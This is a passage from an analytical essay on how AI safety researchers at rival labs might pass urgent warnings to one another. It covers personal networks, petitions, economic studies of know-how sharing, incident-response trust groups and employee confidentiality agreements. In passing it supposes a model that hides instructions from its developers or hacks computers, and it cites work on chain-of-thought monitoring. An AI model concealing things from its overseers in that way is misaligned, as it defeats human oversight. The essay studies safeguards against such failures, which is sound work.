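Training programmes create ties earlier in people's careers. MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers, some of whom work at the labs, and participants who train together can end up at rival companies. Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley also create ties among people from different non-profits and visiting lab staff.

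An online discussion of the monitorability paper shows that even a well-connected researcher can know little about a rival lab's internal debates. A commenter suggested that safety researchers had once broadly agreed on a training method that rewards good reasoning steps instead of good results. Shah disagreed. He recalled that many people at OpenAI had opposed the method on safety grounds, and guessed that perhaps five to ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees had favoured it. He said he didn't know what had been happening at Anthropic, although he had just finished a paper with five people from there. The question was about research opinions, which are much less sensitive than an unreleased model's faults.

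All these meeting places favour researchers who live in the Bay Area or London. According to the Stanford account, the conversations behind the monitorability paper took place in those two areas, and most of the paper's authors work for organisations based there. A safety researcher in Zurich or New York, where the labs also have offices, is less likely to meet researchers from rival labs by chance.

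Papers, meetings and petitions tend to connect people who publish. The engineers who would shut off a compromised system at night rarely write alignment papers. Security staff have their own conferences and response networks, including FIRST, and may know their counterparts at other labs through these. If so, the labs have two sets of personal ties, one among safety researchers and one among security staff, and a warning about a model that hacks computers may have to pass between the two groups inside each company.

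### Three petitions in 2026

Petitions reach many more people than papers. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that the letter asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to put aside their differences and refuse as well.

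The organisers saw the letter as a way to let staff at each company know that people at the other were resisting the Pentagon too. They believed the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (quoted in Reece, 2026).

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and The Decoder gave an early split of 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, from the less established site WrittenlyHub, later counted 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

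The figures on job moves in the previous section suggested that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the fewest ties to each other. The letter shows that staff at OpenAI and Google can still organise together, but not how many of them know each other. Somebody at each company had to agree on the text, or at least help to spread it, while hundreds of others could sign without knowing anyone at the other company. "Google" here also means the whole company, and most of its employees have nothing to do with Google DeepMind or AI safety.

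In March some employees of Google and OpenAI went further and signed, in a personal capacity, a court brief supporting Anthropic in its legal fight with the Pentagon. The companies' leaders were on very bad terms at the time. Fortune reports that Dario Amodei had called OpenAI's approach to its own Pentagon deal "safety theater" and some of Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Altman appeared to answer with a veiled attack on Anthropic. OpenAI staff who signed the brief during that quarrel took a professional risk, so it is stronger evidence of goodwill between the labs' employees than a signature on a popular letter.

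Hundreds of employees had publicly told their leaders what they wanted, but the leaders decided otherwise. In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI had made a similar deal, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that only Anthropic had refused. An employee who receives a warning from a friend at another lab may likewise fail to persuade their own company's leaders.

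The third petition had the support of the labs' leaders. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. It says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its website lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has slightly fewer names but breaks them down by employer.

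| Petition and count | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", early count | 175 | nearly 50 | – | – | about 225 |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", later count | 573 | 93 | – | – | 666 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | 191 | 330 | 533 | 80 | 1,134 |

The number of OpenAI signatories rose from 93 to 330 between the two petitions, while Google's fell by two-thirds. The comparison is rough because the petitions had different subjects and the Hugging Face incident had just alarmed people inside the labs. But OpenAI's staff also had much less to fear in July. Pachocki and Chen signed near the top of the list. Altman called the petition "very important" and indicated that OpenAI had taken part in its "language", according to reporters' notes reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Anthropic's chief executive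 and several co-founders signed too, and the company publicly backed the petition in a statement that appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

A petition that employers approve of is weak evidence about what staff would do without approval. The February letter and the March brief are better tests, because the signers opposed something their own employers might do or had done. But they revealed only their own opinions, such as that mass surveillance is wrong, which they could do without breaking a confidentiality agreement. The researcher in the Friday case would have to reveal the employer's confidential information.

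Signature counts are also only as reliable as the organisers' checks. In akrolsmir's copy, 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous, so outsiders can't confirm that they work where the list says. The 867 named signatures are easier to trust, since a chief scientist or head of safety would soon object to a forged one. Anthropic's statement confirms that its chief executive, several co-founders and some senior staff signed. Even genuine anonymous signatures are of little use for passing on warnings, because readers can't tell whom to contact.

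The named part of the list gives many people's job titles, including those of Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety; Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google; and Ethan Perez, an alignment team lead at Anthropic. Someone with an urgent warning and no friend at the other lab could use it to find a plausible recipient who has already said in public that the labs may need to coordinate. But the list doesn't give phone numbers, and it goes out of date. It still shows Jacob Coxon as an Anthropic employee, although he resigned in September. It also includes a recruiter, a content producer and several salespeople, who would not know how to handle a technical warning.

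Many of the same people write the papers and sign the petitions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* has 41 authors, and at least 16 of them, including Baker, Shah and Perez, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Nanda, Batson and Lindsey, who co-wrote the interpretability survey, also signed. A researcher in this group may have several ways to reach the same few people at a rival lab, while a colleague outside it has none.

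Schulman, whose name is first on the list, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A researcher at OpenAI can now assume that Perez worries about the pace of AI development and that he knows many people at OpenAI worry too, which could save a few minutes of explanation on the phone. Schulman added that he would like the labs to start designing those mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved, which implies that the statement had not created any.

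### How a rival's motives look from inside

A warning can fail because its recipients doubt the sender's motives. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published in November, about three months after Zarkesh left, argues that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors.

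The argument starts from Anthropic's justification for building powerful AI, which is partly that others would do it less responsibly. If its staff came to believe that OpenAI was also trying to be careful, they would find it harder to justify racing ahead of it. Zarkesh thinks this affects individuals too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work might be doing harm. Zarkesh found that possibility harder to dismiss as Anthropic's competitors came to share more of its concerns about AI.

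The letter's best example is OpenAI's recent publication of its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and so give rivals a rough idea of how good its basic training is. Zarkesh says that labs guard few things more closely, and calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. Although the letter favors cooperation between labs, it concedes that OpenAI may expect a competitive benefit if the industry uses this measure to control its pace.

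A warning would raise the same suspicion. If OpenAI told Anthropic that a certain training method was dangerous, Anthropic's managers might wonder whether OpenAI just wanted them to stop using it. A friend's word would reassure the person who took the call more than it would those managers.

Zarkesh's account may exaggerate the problem. Zarkesh left partly out of doubt that Anthropic was good for the world, and had worked on capabilities and infrastructure instead of safety. Safety researchers have more reason to read rivals' work and more chances to meet the people who wrote it. Some of Anthropic's distrust may also rest on experience, since its founders used to work at OpenAI. Anthropic's statement on the July petition welcomed "broad agreement across the field", which suggests the company doesn't dismiss everything its competitors say about safety.

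Zarkesh's change of mind suggests that contact with people at other labs might reduce the suspicion. That change grew stronger over three months, through hundreds of conversations with employees at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic, so few have had the same experience. Staff who stay can still meet researchers at rival labs at workshops or write papers with them, and those who do regularly will find it easier to judge whether an urgent call is sincere.

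## Do people at rival firms pass each other useful information?

There is no public count of the warnings that safety researchers have passed to friends at rival labs. But sociologists and economists have spent fifty years studying how information travels through acquaintances, including engineers whose employers compete directly. They mostly find that people do pass information this way, though it often travels slowly, and that they share much less when the information is a valuable secret.

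### Why acquaintances hear different news

In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) argued that acquaintances can be more useful than close friends. Close friends tend to know many of the same people, so they hear the same news. An acquaintance moves in other circles and hears other things. Weak ties are therefore often the only links between groups.

Granovetter studied a random sample of people in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. According to PMI's *Strong results from weak ties* (2019), 56 per cent had found the job through a personal contact, and 84 per cent of those saw that contact only occasionally or rarely. The second figure is weaker evidence for the value of acquaintances than it seems, because most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances would supply most of the leads even if each was less useful than a friend. A 2022 study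 of 20 million LinkedIn users partly answers that objection by finding that a stronger tie was less likely than a weaker one to lead to a job, according to Minnesota Daily's *Think about all of the people you know*.

A job tip is easy to give and rarely reveals a secret, so these studies show that information travels through weak ties, but not that an acquaintance would take a risk for someone. The sociologist David Knoke told Minnesota Daily that people should be somewhat sceptical of what weak contacts tell them, because those contacts barely know them, but that they still get a lead to look into. A lead is enough when the warning is "check your system for X". Granovetter also noted that ties too slight to count in ordinary life may matter in a disaster. A researcher whose only contact at a rival lab is someone they met at a workshop last year should probably still call that person with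 an urgent warning.

### Steel mills that helped their competitors

Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. He interviewed managers at 11 firms, mostly by telephone. He chose the four largest producers, picked six others at random, and added Quanex because people elsewhere in the industry told him it behaved differently.

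All ten of the firms von Hippel had originally chosen traded know-how, by which he means practical expertise that is held in engineers' heads and that firms often treat as a trade secret. Some traded with direct competitors. Others tried to avoid that, but knew that whatever they told a non-competitor might reach a competitor later. Only Quanex, which was not one of the original ten, refused to trade. It thought it had nothing to learn from the minimills and considered specialty steel makers its real competitors. It said those firms normally kept their secrets.

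An engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference. The engineer who took the call kept the answer to himself if he thought it was vital to his own firm. If it was merely useful, and the caller seemed likely to have useful information for him one day, he helped. He might run a simulation for the caller on his firm's computers. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept a record of favours, but people felt a strong obligation to return them, and managers at two of the firms both used the phrase "must be reciprocal".

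The steel engineers made these decisions themselves, within general guidelines from top management, and von Hippel thinks that made trading information easy. Safety researchers at AI labs, by contrast, normally need sign-off. The engineers' trading sometimes cost their employers money. One firm was earning an extra $140 a ton on a particular shape because no other minimill could roll it, until its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

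Von Hippel could not check what managers told him about their trading, although all ten firms described it in detail and in similar terms. He also did not measure how fast the help arrived. His examples from other industries suggest that it seldom had to be fast. For example, process engineers at a maker of waferboard, a wood panel similar to plywood, got advice from competitors about a machine that kept jamming, but they could have gone on clearing it by hand.

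It is also unclear how common such trading is. In pilot interviews in other industries, von Hippel and his students found that it seemed widespread among aerospace firms and waferboard mills, but rare or absent among powdered-metal fabricators and producers of klenow, a biological enzyme. Fifteen years later, Dahl and Pedersen (2003) still treated the question as open, giving *Knowledge Flows through Informal Contacts in Industrial Clusters* the subtitle "Myths or Realities?" AI labs may not fit either pattern neatly, because their safety researchers publish a good deal and help one another with papers, while the people who train the models guard their methods closely.

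### When sharing pays

Von Hippel explains the trading with a simple game. Two firms each hold a piece of know-how that the other lacks, and each must decide whether to share it. R is the value of a piece of know-how to a firm when its rival also has it, and ΔR is the extra value when the rival doesn't have it. The table shows what one firm earns, using von Hippel's formulas and invented values of R = 10 and ΔR = 4.

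| | Rival shares | Rival keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 2R = 20 | R = 10 |
| Firm keeps quiet | 2R + ΔR = 24 | R + ΔR = 14 |

In a single exchange, the firm earns 4 more by keeping quiet, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both keep quiet and earn 14 each, although they would earn 20 each if both shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it exists only if R is greater than ΔR. If ΔR were 12, the firms would earn 22 each by keeping quiet, more than by sharing, so they would have no reason to trade information.

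Firms that expect to deal with each other again have a reason to share. Suppose that a firm never again helps a rival that took its help and gave nothing back. By keeping quiet once, the rival gains ΔR today but loses R − ΔR in every later round. If *d* is the chance that there will be another round each time, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*). Sharing is then worthwhile if

*d*(R − ΔR)/(1 − *d*) ≥ ΔR, which simplifies to *d* ≥ ΔR/R.

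This is a standard result for repeated games, though von Hippel does not work it out himself. With the values in the table, the firms will share if the chance of dealing again is at least 40 per cent. If ΔR rises to 9, the chance must be at least 90 per cent. So the more valuable a secret is, the more confident its owner has to be that the other firm will return the favour.

The value of a secret can also change within weeks. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely. When a competition for an important government contract was approaching, they stopped sharing anything that might affect who won, and they started again once the contract had been awarded. Von Hippel argues that a rival usually has time to solve a problem by itself, but not just before a deadline, so ΔR rises sharply. The release of a new AI model could have the same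 effect on what researchers will tell their friends.

Of the four kinds of warning, "check your system for X" fits the conditions best. It reveals little that a competitor could use, and the other lab can return the favour when its own staff find a fault. ΔR might even be negative. An accident at one lab could bring public anger or new restrictions on all of them, so the sender's employer could benefit from the rival fixing the problem even if the two labs never dealt with each other again. Von Hippel mentions chemical companies that share what they know about the hazards of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, as a case where spreading information may benefit competitors.

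A description of the failure would often pass the test too, but probably not just before a launch. A competitor that learned then that a new model hides instructions from its developers could use the news to win customers.

Technical evidence will usually be too valuable to share informally, because what it reveals about a lab's training methods may stay useful to rivals for years. Von Hippel expects firms to use formal sales or licences for know-how that valuable. For a warning, the equivalent would be an agreement between the labs on what the recipient may do with the evidence.

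Internal plans are even harder to share, because they are most sensitive when a friend at another lab could still use the information. A release date, for example, stops being secret on the day of the release, but by then a warning is too late.

This reasoning treats each company as a single player, but an individual researcher decides whether to call. The call could get the researcher fired within days, even if it might bring the employer a useful tip a year later. Von Hippel saw that an employee's interests could differ from the firm's. He suggested that an engineer who helps people at other firms may find it easier to get a job there, as long as he doesn't give away vital secrets, because "no one wants to hire someone with a penchant for betrayal". AI researchers change employers often, so they have good reason to want a reputation for being both helpful and discreet, which should encourage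 them to give friends short hints rather than send them logs.

### What a company learns from the people who leave it

An American patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so economists use citations to trace how knowledge moves between firms. They can also use the names on patents to follow inventors from one employer to the next.

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, studied citations to important semiconductor patents and the moves of leading patent holders between firms. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, especially Silicon Valley, and later researchers cite their work as evidence that engineers spread knowledge within a region by changing jobs. This may be weak evidence about friendship, because engineers take what they know to a new employer even if they never speak to an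 old colleague again.

Knowledge that flows back to the place an inventor left is better evidence of personal ties. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), in *Gone but not forgotten*, estimated that about 50 per cent more knowledge flowed to an inventor's former location than if the inventor had never lived there. They attributed much of this to relationships formed while people worked at the same organisation, and ruled out companies' knowledge-management systems as the explanation. The effect was nearly twice as large between fields as within one. People in the same field probably meet or read each other's papers anyway, so an old friendship adds more when two people work on different things. If that holds for AI labs, a safety researcher's friendship with a former colleague on a rival's security team could be more valuable than another friendship with a safety researcher.

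Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, asked whether a company that loses an inventor then learns more from the inventor's new employer. They studied 154 semiconductor firms with about 42,000 patents and identified 450 moves between the firms from 1980 to 1994. For every pair of firms in every year, they counted how often one firm cited the other's patents. They controlled for alliances, hiring in the opposite direction, similarity of technology and past citations.

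When an inventor moved between firms that were far apart, the old employer cited the new one about 25 per cent more than it otherwise would have. The move made no significant difference if the firms were in the same metropolitan area or, for foreign firms, the same country. Corredoira and Rosenkopf argue that this is because engineers who live near each other already have many ways to swap news, so one more adds nothing. Neighbouring firms did cite each other more in general.

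If this holds for the labs, a researcher's move between Google DeepMind in London and a lab in San Francisco would be more valuable as a channel than a move between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are in the same city. The history of incident response suggested almost the opposite, that people come to trust those who are nearby. Both could be true, since neighbours may trust each other more but gain little from one extra acquaintance.

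The result for distant firms is somewhat uncertain. Corredoira and Rosenkopf also ran three tests that compared each pair of firms only with itself over time. Losing an inventor still raised citations in two tests but had no significant effect in the third. The difference between near and distant moves was weaker, and was not significant at the usual level in any of the three.

The extra citations also don't prove that former colleagues talked to each other. When a respected colleague leaves for a competitor, those who stay may start reading that competitor's patents more carefully. Corredoira and Rosenkopf say that either mechanism would produce the pattern they found. They also quote earlier research about an engineer who usually kept in touch with former collaborators by "passing back old information" about his previous work. That is much safer than sharing information that is only a few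 hours old, as in the Friday case.

Patent data are also far too slow to show whether an urgent warning would arrive. Corredoira and Rosenkopf counted any move in the previous five years, partly because citations to a patent tend to peak three to five years after it is granted. On average, more than four years separated an inventor's last patent application at the old firm from the first at the new one. These data can't distinguish a friend who passed on something useful the same night from one who took six months.

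### How incident responders use trust

Computer-security responders have to act within hours or days, so their experience is more relevant to urgent warnings. The best documented case is the 1988 Internet worm, which Slayton and Clarke describe in their history of the field.

On 2 November 1988, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, began to spread through thousands of computers. He had meant it as a harmless experiment, but it overloaded the machines and brought the Internet to a halt. For two days, computer scientists at universities and research centres across the United States worked around the clock to stop it, conferring by e-mail and telephone. At times they wondered whether a program they had been sent was really a repair or another virus, and whether a caller was really from MIT. People who already knew one another could settle such doubts, and the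 responders concluded afterwards that "the 'old boy' network worked".

The response to the worm shows that scientists can handle an emergency overnight through personal contacts. But those scientists worked for institutions that did not sell rival products, and they were all under the same attack.

A year later, personal contacts did much worse against another worm, WANK, which infected computers around the world on a different network. Scientists at separate sites analysed it independently and made small errors that kept them from seeing they all had the same program. Responders later said they could have acted faster with a way to share information "among trusted individuals". Two AI labs could make the same mistake if each saw a similar fault in its own model, described it in its own terms and assumed the problem was unique.

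Responders therefore developed ways to extend trust to people they didn't know. When teams set up FIRST, their global forum, they required each new member to have a nomination from an existing member and approval from two-thirds of the steering committee. DFN-CERT, a German team, joined with help from Barbara Fraser, who worked at the main American response centre. She met Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, one of DFN-CERT's founders, at a technical meeting in Amsterdam in July 1993 and again at FIRST's conference a month later, and soon vouched for his team.

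Smaller groups of individuals use similar rules. Trident, a web portal for running such groups, lets a member nominate and vouch for someone, then prompts the other members to vouch too. Anyone with doubts can raise them privately with an administrator. The newcomer becomes active only after receiving enough vouches and vouching for some others in turn.

A practitioner quoted in *Incident Response Communications* says the group would expel a member who leaked information, and potentially whoever had referred that member. This gives members a strong reason to recommend only people they trust. A safety researcher who introduces a friend to a colleague at another lab also risks some of their reputation, which makes the introduction more valuable but may make the researcher slower to offer it. Researchers need to make these introductions before an emergency.

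People often share the details of an incident privately even when their group has a mailing list. Jisc reports that one-to-one exchanges seem to settle at about 80 per cent of the information shared in security communities. According to Trident's manual, people in a crisis ask for indicators of an attack, such as the addresses of malicious sites, and want them sent directly instead of to the list. This is presumably quicker and more discreet, but everyone else on the list misses the information. The manual also mentions a limit of roughly 100 members, and at least two people interviewed at a 2015 workshop thought trust begins to fall noticeably above that size.

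There is little direct evidence about what happens when a key person leaves one of these groups. In the half-joking account in Trident's manual, they usually start with a single leader who sets up the mailing list, asks around about each proposed member, decides whom to admit and keeps a spreadsheet of contact details that soon goes out of date. If that leader left suddenly, the others could still call the people they knew, but they might not know who else belonged or how to reach them.

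Slayton and Clarke say that moves between universities, government and companies helped incident response grow as a field. Ken van Wyk, an early member of the American centre, left after four years to help build a response team at the Defense Department. While there, he organised the first of a series of small meetings where FIRST members could talk more openly than at the annual conference. But van Wyk kept doing the same kind of work with the same people, while a safety researcher who moves to a competing lab may find old colleagues more careful about what they say.

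The responders did not want to depend on friendships for ever. Within weeks of the 1988 worm, the US government research agency DARPA had set up the American centre as a single point of contact, reachable at any hour. Some of its first staff had no experience of computer security, and most had not belonged to the group of friends who stopped the worm, so callers had to trust the centre rather than the person who answered the phone. In 1999 Kossakowski and Moira West-Brown, a manager at the centre, called for a global system to replace the "less reliable" one based on trust between individuals. Both had made many personal connections of this kind and knew their strengths and limits.

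EDUCAUSE Review's *How Can We Trust?* summarises research on security staff and concludes that tightly controlled sharing between trusted individuals will probably remain critical, even though institutions do much to build those relationships. In the 1990s, FIRST's planners feared that competition and strict confidentiality agreements would stop commercial teams from cooperating, but Slayton and Clarke found that these worries seem to have faded. That is encouraging for the labs, whose researchers face both obstacles, although response teams usually discussed attacks by outsiders.

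### Eight friends and one ban

Even if dozens of safety researchers have friends at rival labs, there may still be a substantial chance that a warning won't get through. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose eight people at one lab know about a danger, and each has a friend at the same rival lab. Each independently has a 20 per cent chance of passing on a warning within a day. The chance that none of them does is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. So the chance that at least one warning gets through is about 83 per cent, even though each person will probably say nothing.

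Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the lab tells all its staff not to discuss the matter and they all obey. The chance of a warning falls to half of 83 per cent, or about 42 per cent. In general, if *n* people each have a chance *p* of passing on the warning, and a ban has a chance *b* of silencing them all, the chance that the rival hears it is (1 − *b*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ). The table uses this formula with *p* kept at 20 per cent.

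| People with a friend at the rival | No ban | 25% chance of a ban | 50% chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 37% | 24% |
| 8 | 83% | 62% | 42% |
| 16 | 97% | 73% | 49% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% | 50% |

Three people who are certain to be free to speak are about as likely to pass on a warning as sixteen who face a 50 per cent chance of a ban that silences them all. If a lab has eight people facing that risk, doubling their number would raise the chance of a warning from 42 to 49 per cent, while halving the chance of a ban would raise it to 62 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of a ban, no number of friendships can raise the chance of a warning above 50 per cent.

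Real bans are less complete than this, because someone might break the rule or have spoken before it arrived. But a lab can produce much the same effect without a special order. If all eight need approval from one legal team and nobody there answers on a Friday night, eight friendships are no more likely than one to get a warning through.

Other obstacles can stop all eight people at once. They may all depend on the same colleague to read the logs, who may be on holiday. Their friends may all work in one team at the rival and have to convince the same sceptical manager. Such overlap is likely to be common, since people who are close tend to know the same people. Two friends in different parts of the rival lab, one in safety and one in security, could therefore be more useful than eight in a single team.

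## What do employment and exit agreements stop a researcher from saying?

In the example of the eight friends, the lab silenced everyone with a special order, but it may not need one, because all eight probably signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined. Some lab employees also face non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising the company, and non-compete agreements, which keep them from working for a rival for a set time. Non-disparagement terms caused a scandal at OpenAI in 2024, but confidentiality agreements do much more to stop an urgent warning.

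### What each agreement forbids

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids an employee from revealing the employer's non-public information. It typically still binds people after they leave, often for as long as the information stays secret. A company can dismiss a current employee who breaks it, and can ask a court for damages or an order to stop the disclosure. Some of the information may also be a trade secret, meaning that it is valuable because it isn't public and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The company can then also sue under trade-secret law, including against a rival that knowingly received the secret.

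A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret. Companies usually ask for one when somebody leaves, in exchange for severance pay or something else the person wants. It may last a few years or a lifetime. If the person breaks it, the company can sue or withhold what it promised.

A non-compete agreement bars a former employee from joining a rival, usually for some months, and the company can ask a court to block the new job. It doesn't restrict what the person says, so it affects warnings only indirectly, by delaying when a researcher who changes labs has colleagues at both.

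The table shows how typical contract terms apply to the four kinds of warning. Individual contracts differ, and the law makes some exceptions, which the next section covers.

| Kind of warning | Confidentiality: current employee | Confidentiality: former employee | Non-disparagement: usually former employees only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check your system for X" | A breach if X comes from an internal finding, though a small one | The same, but the company can't dismiss the caller | No breach unless the hint implies that the old lab is at fault |
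| Description of the failure | A breach without sign-off | A breach until the lab publishes the failure | Probably a breach, even if every word is true |
| Technical evidence | A serious breach, and possibly a trade-secret case | The same, and merely having kept the files may be a breach | Adds little |
| Internal plans | A serious breach | A breach until the plans become public | A breach if the caller presents the plans as reckless |

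A confidentiality agreement covers all four kinds of warning. Even the one-line hint is covered, because the researcher in the Friday case knows what to look for only from the employer's logs. But the agreement stops covering a fault once the lab has published it. After OpenAI disclosed its six incidents in September 2026, anyone at any lab could tell a friend to read the disclosure and search for the same thing. A researcher who finds a fault similar to a published one can give a useful hint by pointing a friend to the publication. This works badly for new kinds of fault, where a warning is most valuable.

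Former employees no longer risk dismissal, but they can usually describe a failure only from memory. A former employee who can produce the logs has probably taken company files, and companies sue over that.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign much harsher terms than these. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed them in Vox on 17 May, just after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned. In the passages that Willison reproduces, the exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned). For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars.

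The demand for lifelong silence was unusual, but the threat to equity shocked people in Silicon Valley more. Technology workers often accept lower salaries in return for a stake that may become valuable years later. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". According to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which carries the opening of Vox's second report, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of their equity if they did not sign fairly quickly.

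Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left that spring without signing the exit agreement. He expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth, a choice few people would make. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to discuss the terms when those who had signed could not.

Sam Altman responded within days with a statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision should not have been in any document, that he had not known about it, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. Vox then published leaked papers that made it harder to believe he had not known. They included incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, for the holding company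 that handles OpenAI's equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that other senior executives had signed such documents too. Altman may not have read everything he signed, but it would be odd for a chief executive to overlook terms about control over employees' equity.

OpenAI had never used the power, but that probably made little difference to departing employees. Suppose a researcher has vested equity worth $2 million and sees a 5 per cent chance of losing all of it over one critical remark. The expected loss is $100,000. Most people would keep quiet to avoid that, and the company would never have to carry out the threat.

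It is unknown how many people the terms silenced. One former employee who had signed thought some colleagues might have felt quite constrained and others might never have noticed the clause. He also doubted that OpenAI could have enforced it without looking extremely bad. IT Brew (2024) adds that it is often unclear how far a court would enforce such clauses. But a departing employee would have had to risk a lot of money to find out.

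People outside OpenAI also disagreed about how much the terms covered. Besides criticism, the agreement barred interference with the company's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. Some readers feared that it could prohibit a safety evaluation that made OpenAI look worse than its competitors, while the former employee thought this reading stretched the meaning of disparagement much too far. This mattered because at least a dozen former OpenAI employees then worked on AI policy, and six more on safety evaluations. It is not clear how many of them had signed the agreement.

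The ban on mentioning the agreement also made it harder for friends to judge what a former employee really thought. If a former OpenAI researcher told a friend at Google DeepMind that nothing at OpenAI was especially worrying, the friend could not tell whether the researcher believed this or said it because of a contract.

### What OpenAI released and what stayed binding

OpenAI reversed the policy on 23 May, six days after the first report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the company's message to former employees, in which it promised not to cancel any vested units whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign therefore should not have cost him his equity. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork.

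OpenAI's statement, as Quartz quotes it, freed former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. The former employee guessed that this exception covered the people who left to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior leavers. If Dario Amodei has such an agreement, it doesn't seem to restrain him much, given his attacks on Altman in 2026.

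OpenAI's reversal let former employees criticise the company but still bound them to confidentiality. They could now say that OpenAI tested its models carelessly, though it remained a breach to say which unreleased model had failed which test. The reversal therefore helped people who wanted to speak publicly about the company's conduct far more than it would have helped someone with a specific warning for a rival lab.

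Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too, though without the threat to vested equity. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged in an online discussion that some of its severance agreements had included them. He said that this conflicted with the company's mission and that it had been removing the terms since June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. That October the company updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, to promise that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed.

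Recent leavers have acted as though these changes are real. In 2026, soon after leaving, Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh publicly criticised Anthropic, and David Robinson criticised OpenAI. They complained mainly about attitudes, incentives and ways of working, which people can discuss without revealing secrets.

The labs have not relaxed confidentiality in the same way. OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns still treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, which includes friends at Anthropic, as misconduct. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers (discussed in a later section), which gives current staff a reason to take such rules seriously.

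### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, a group of current and former lab employees argued that confidentiality was the larger problem. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to deal with them. They thought ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts and no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them.

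They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not use non-disparagement terms to stop criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those recipients, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
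4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Thirteen people signed the letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of any lab who signed by name. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, less than two weeks after OpenAI had promised to stop punishing critics. The well-known computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

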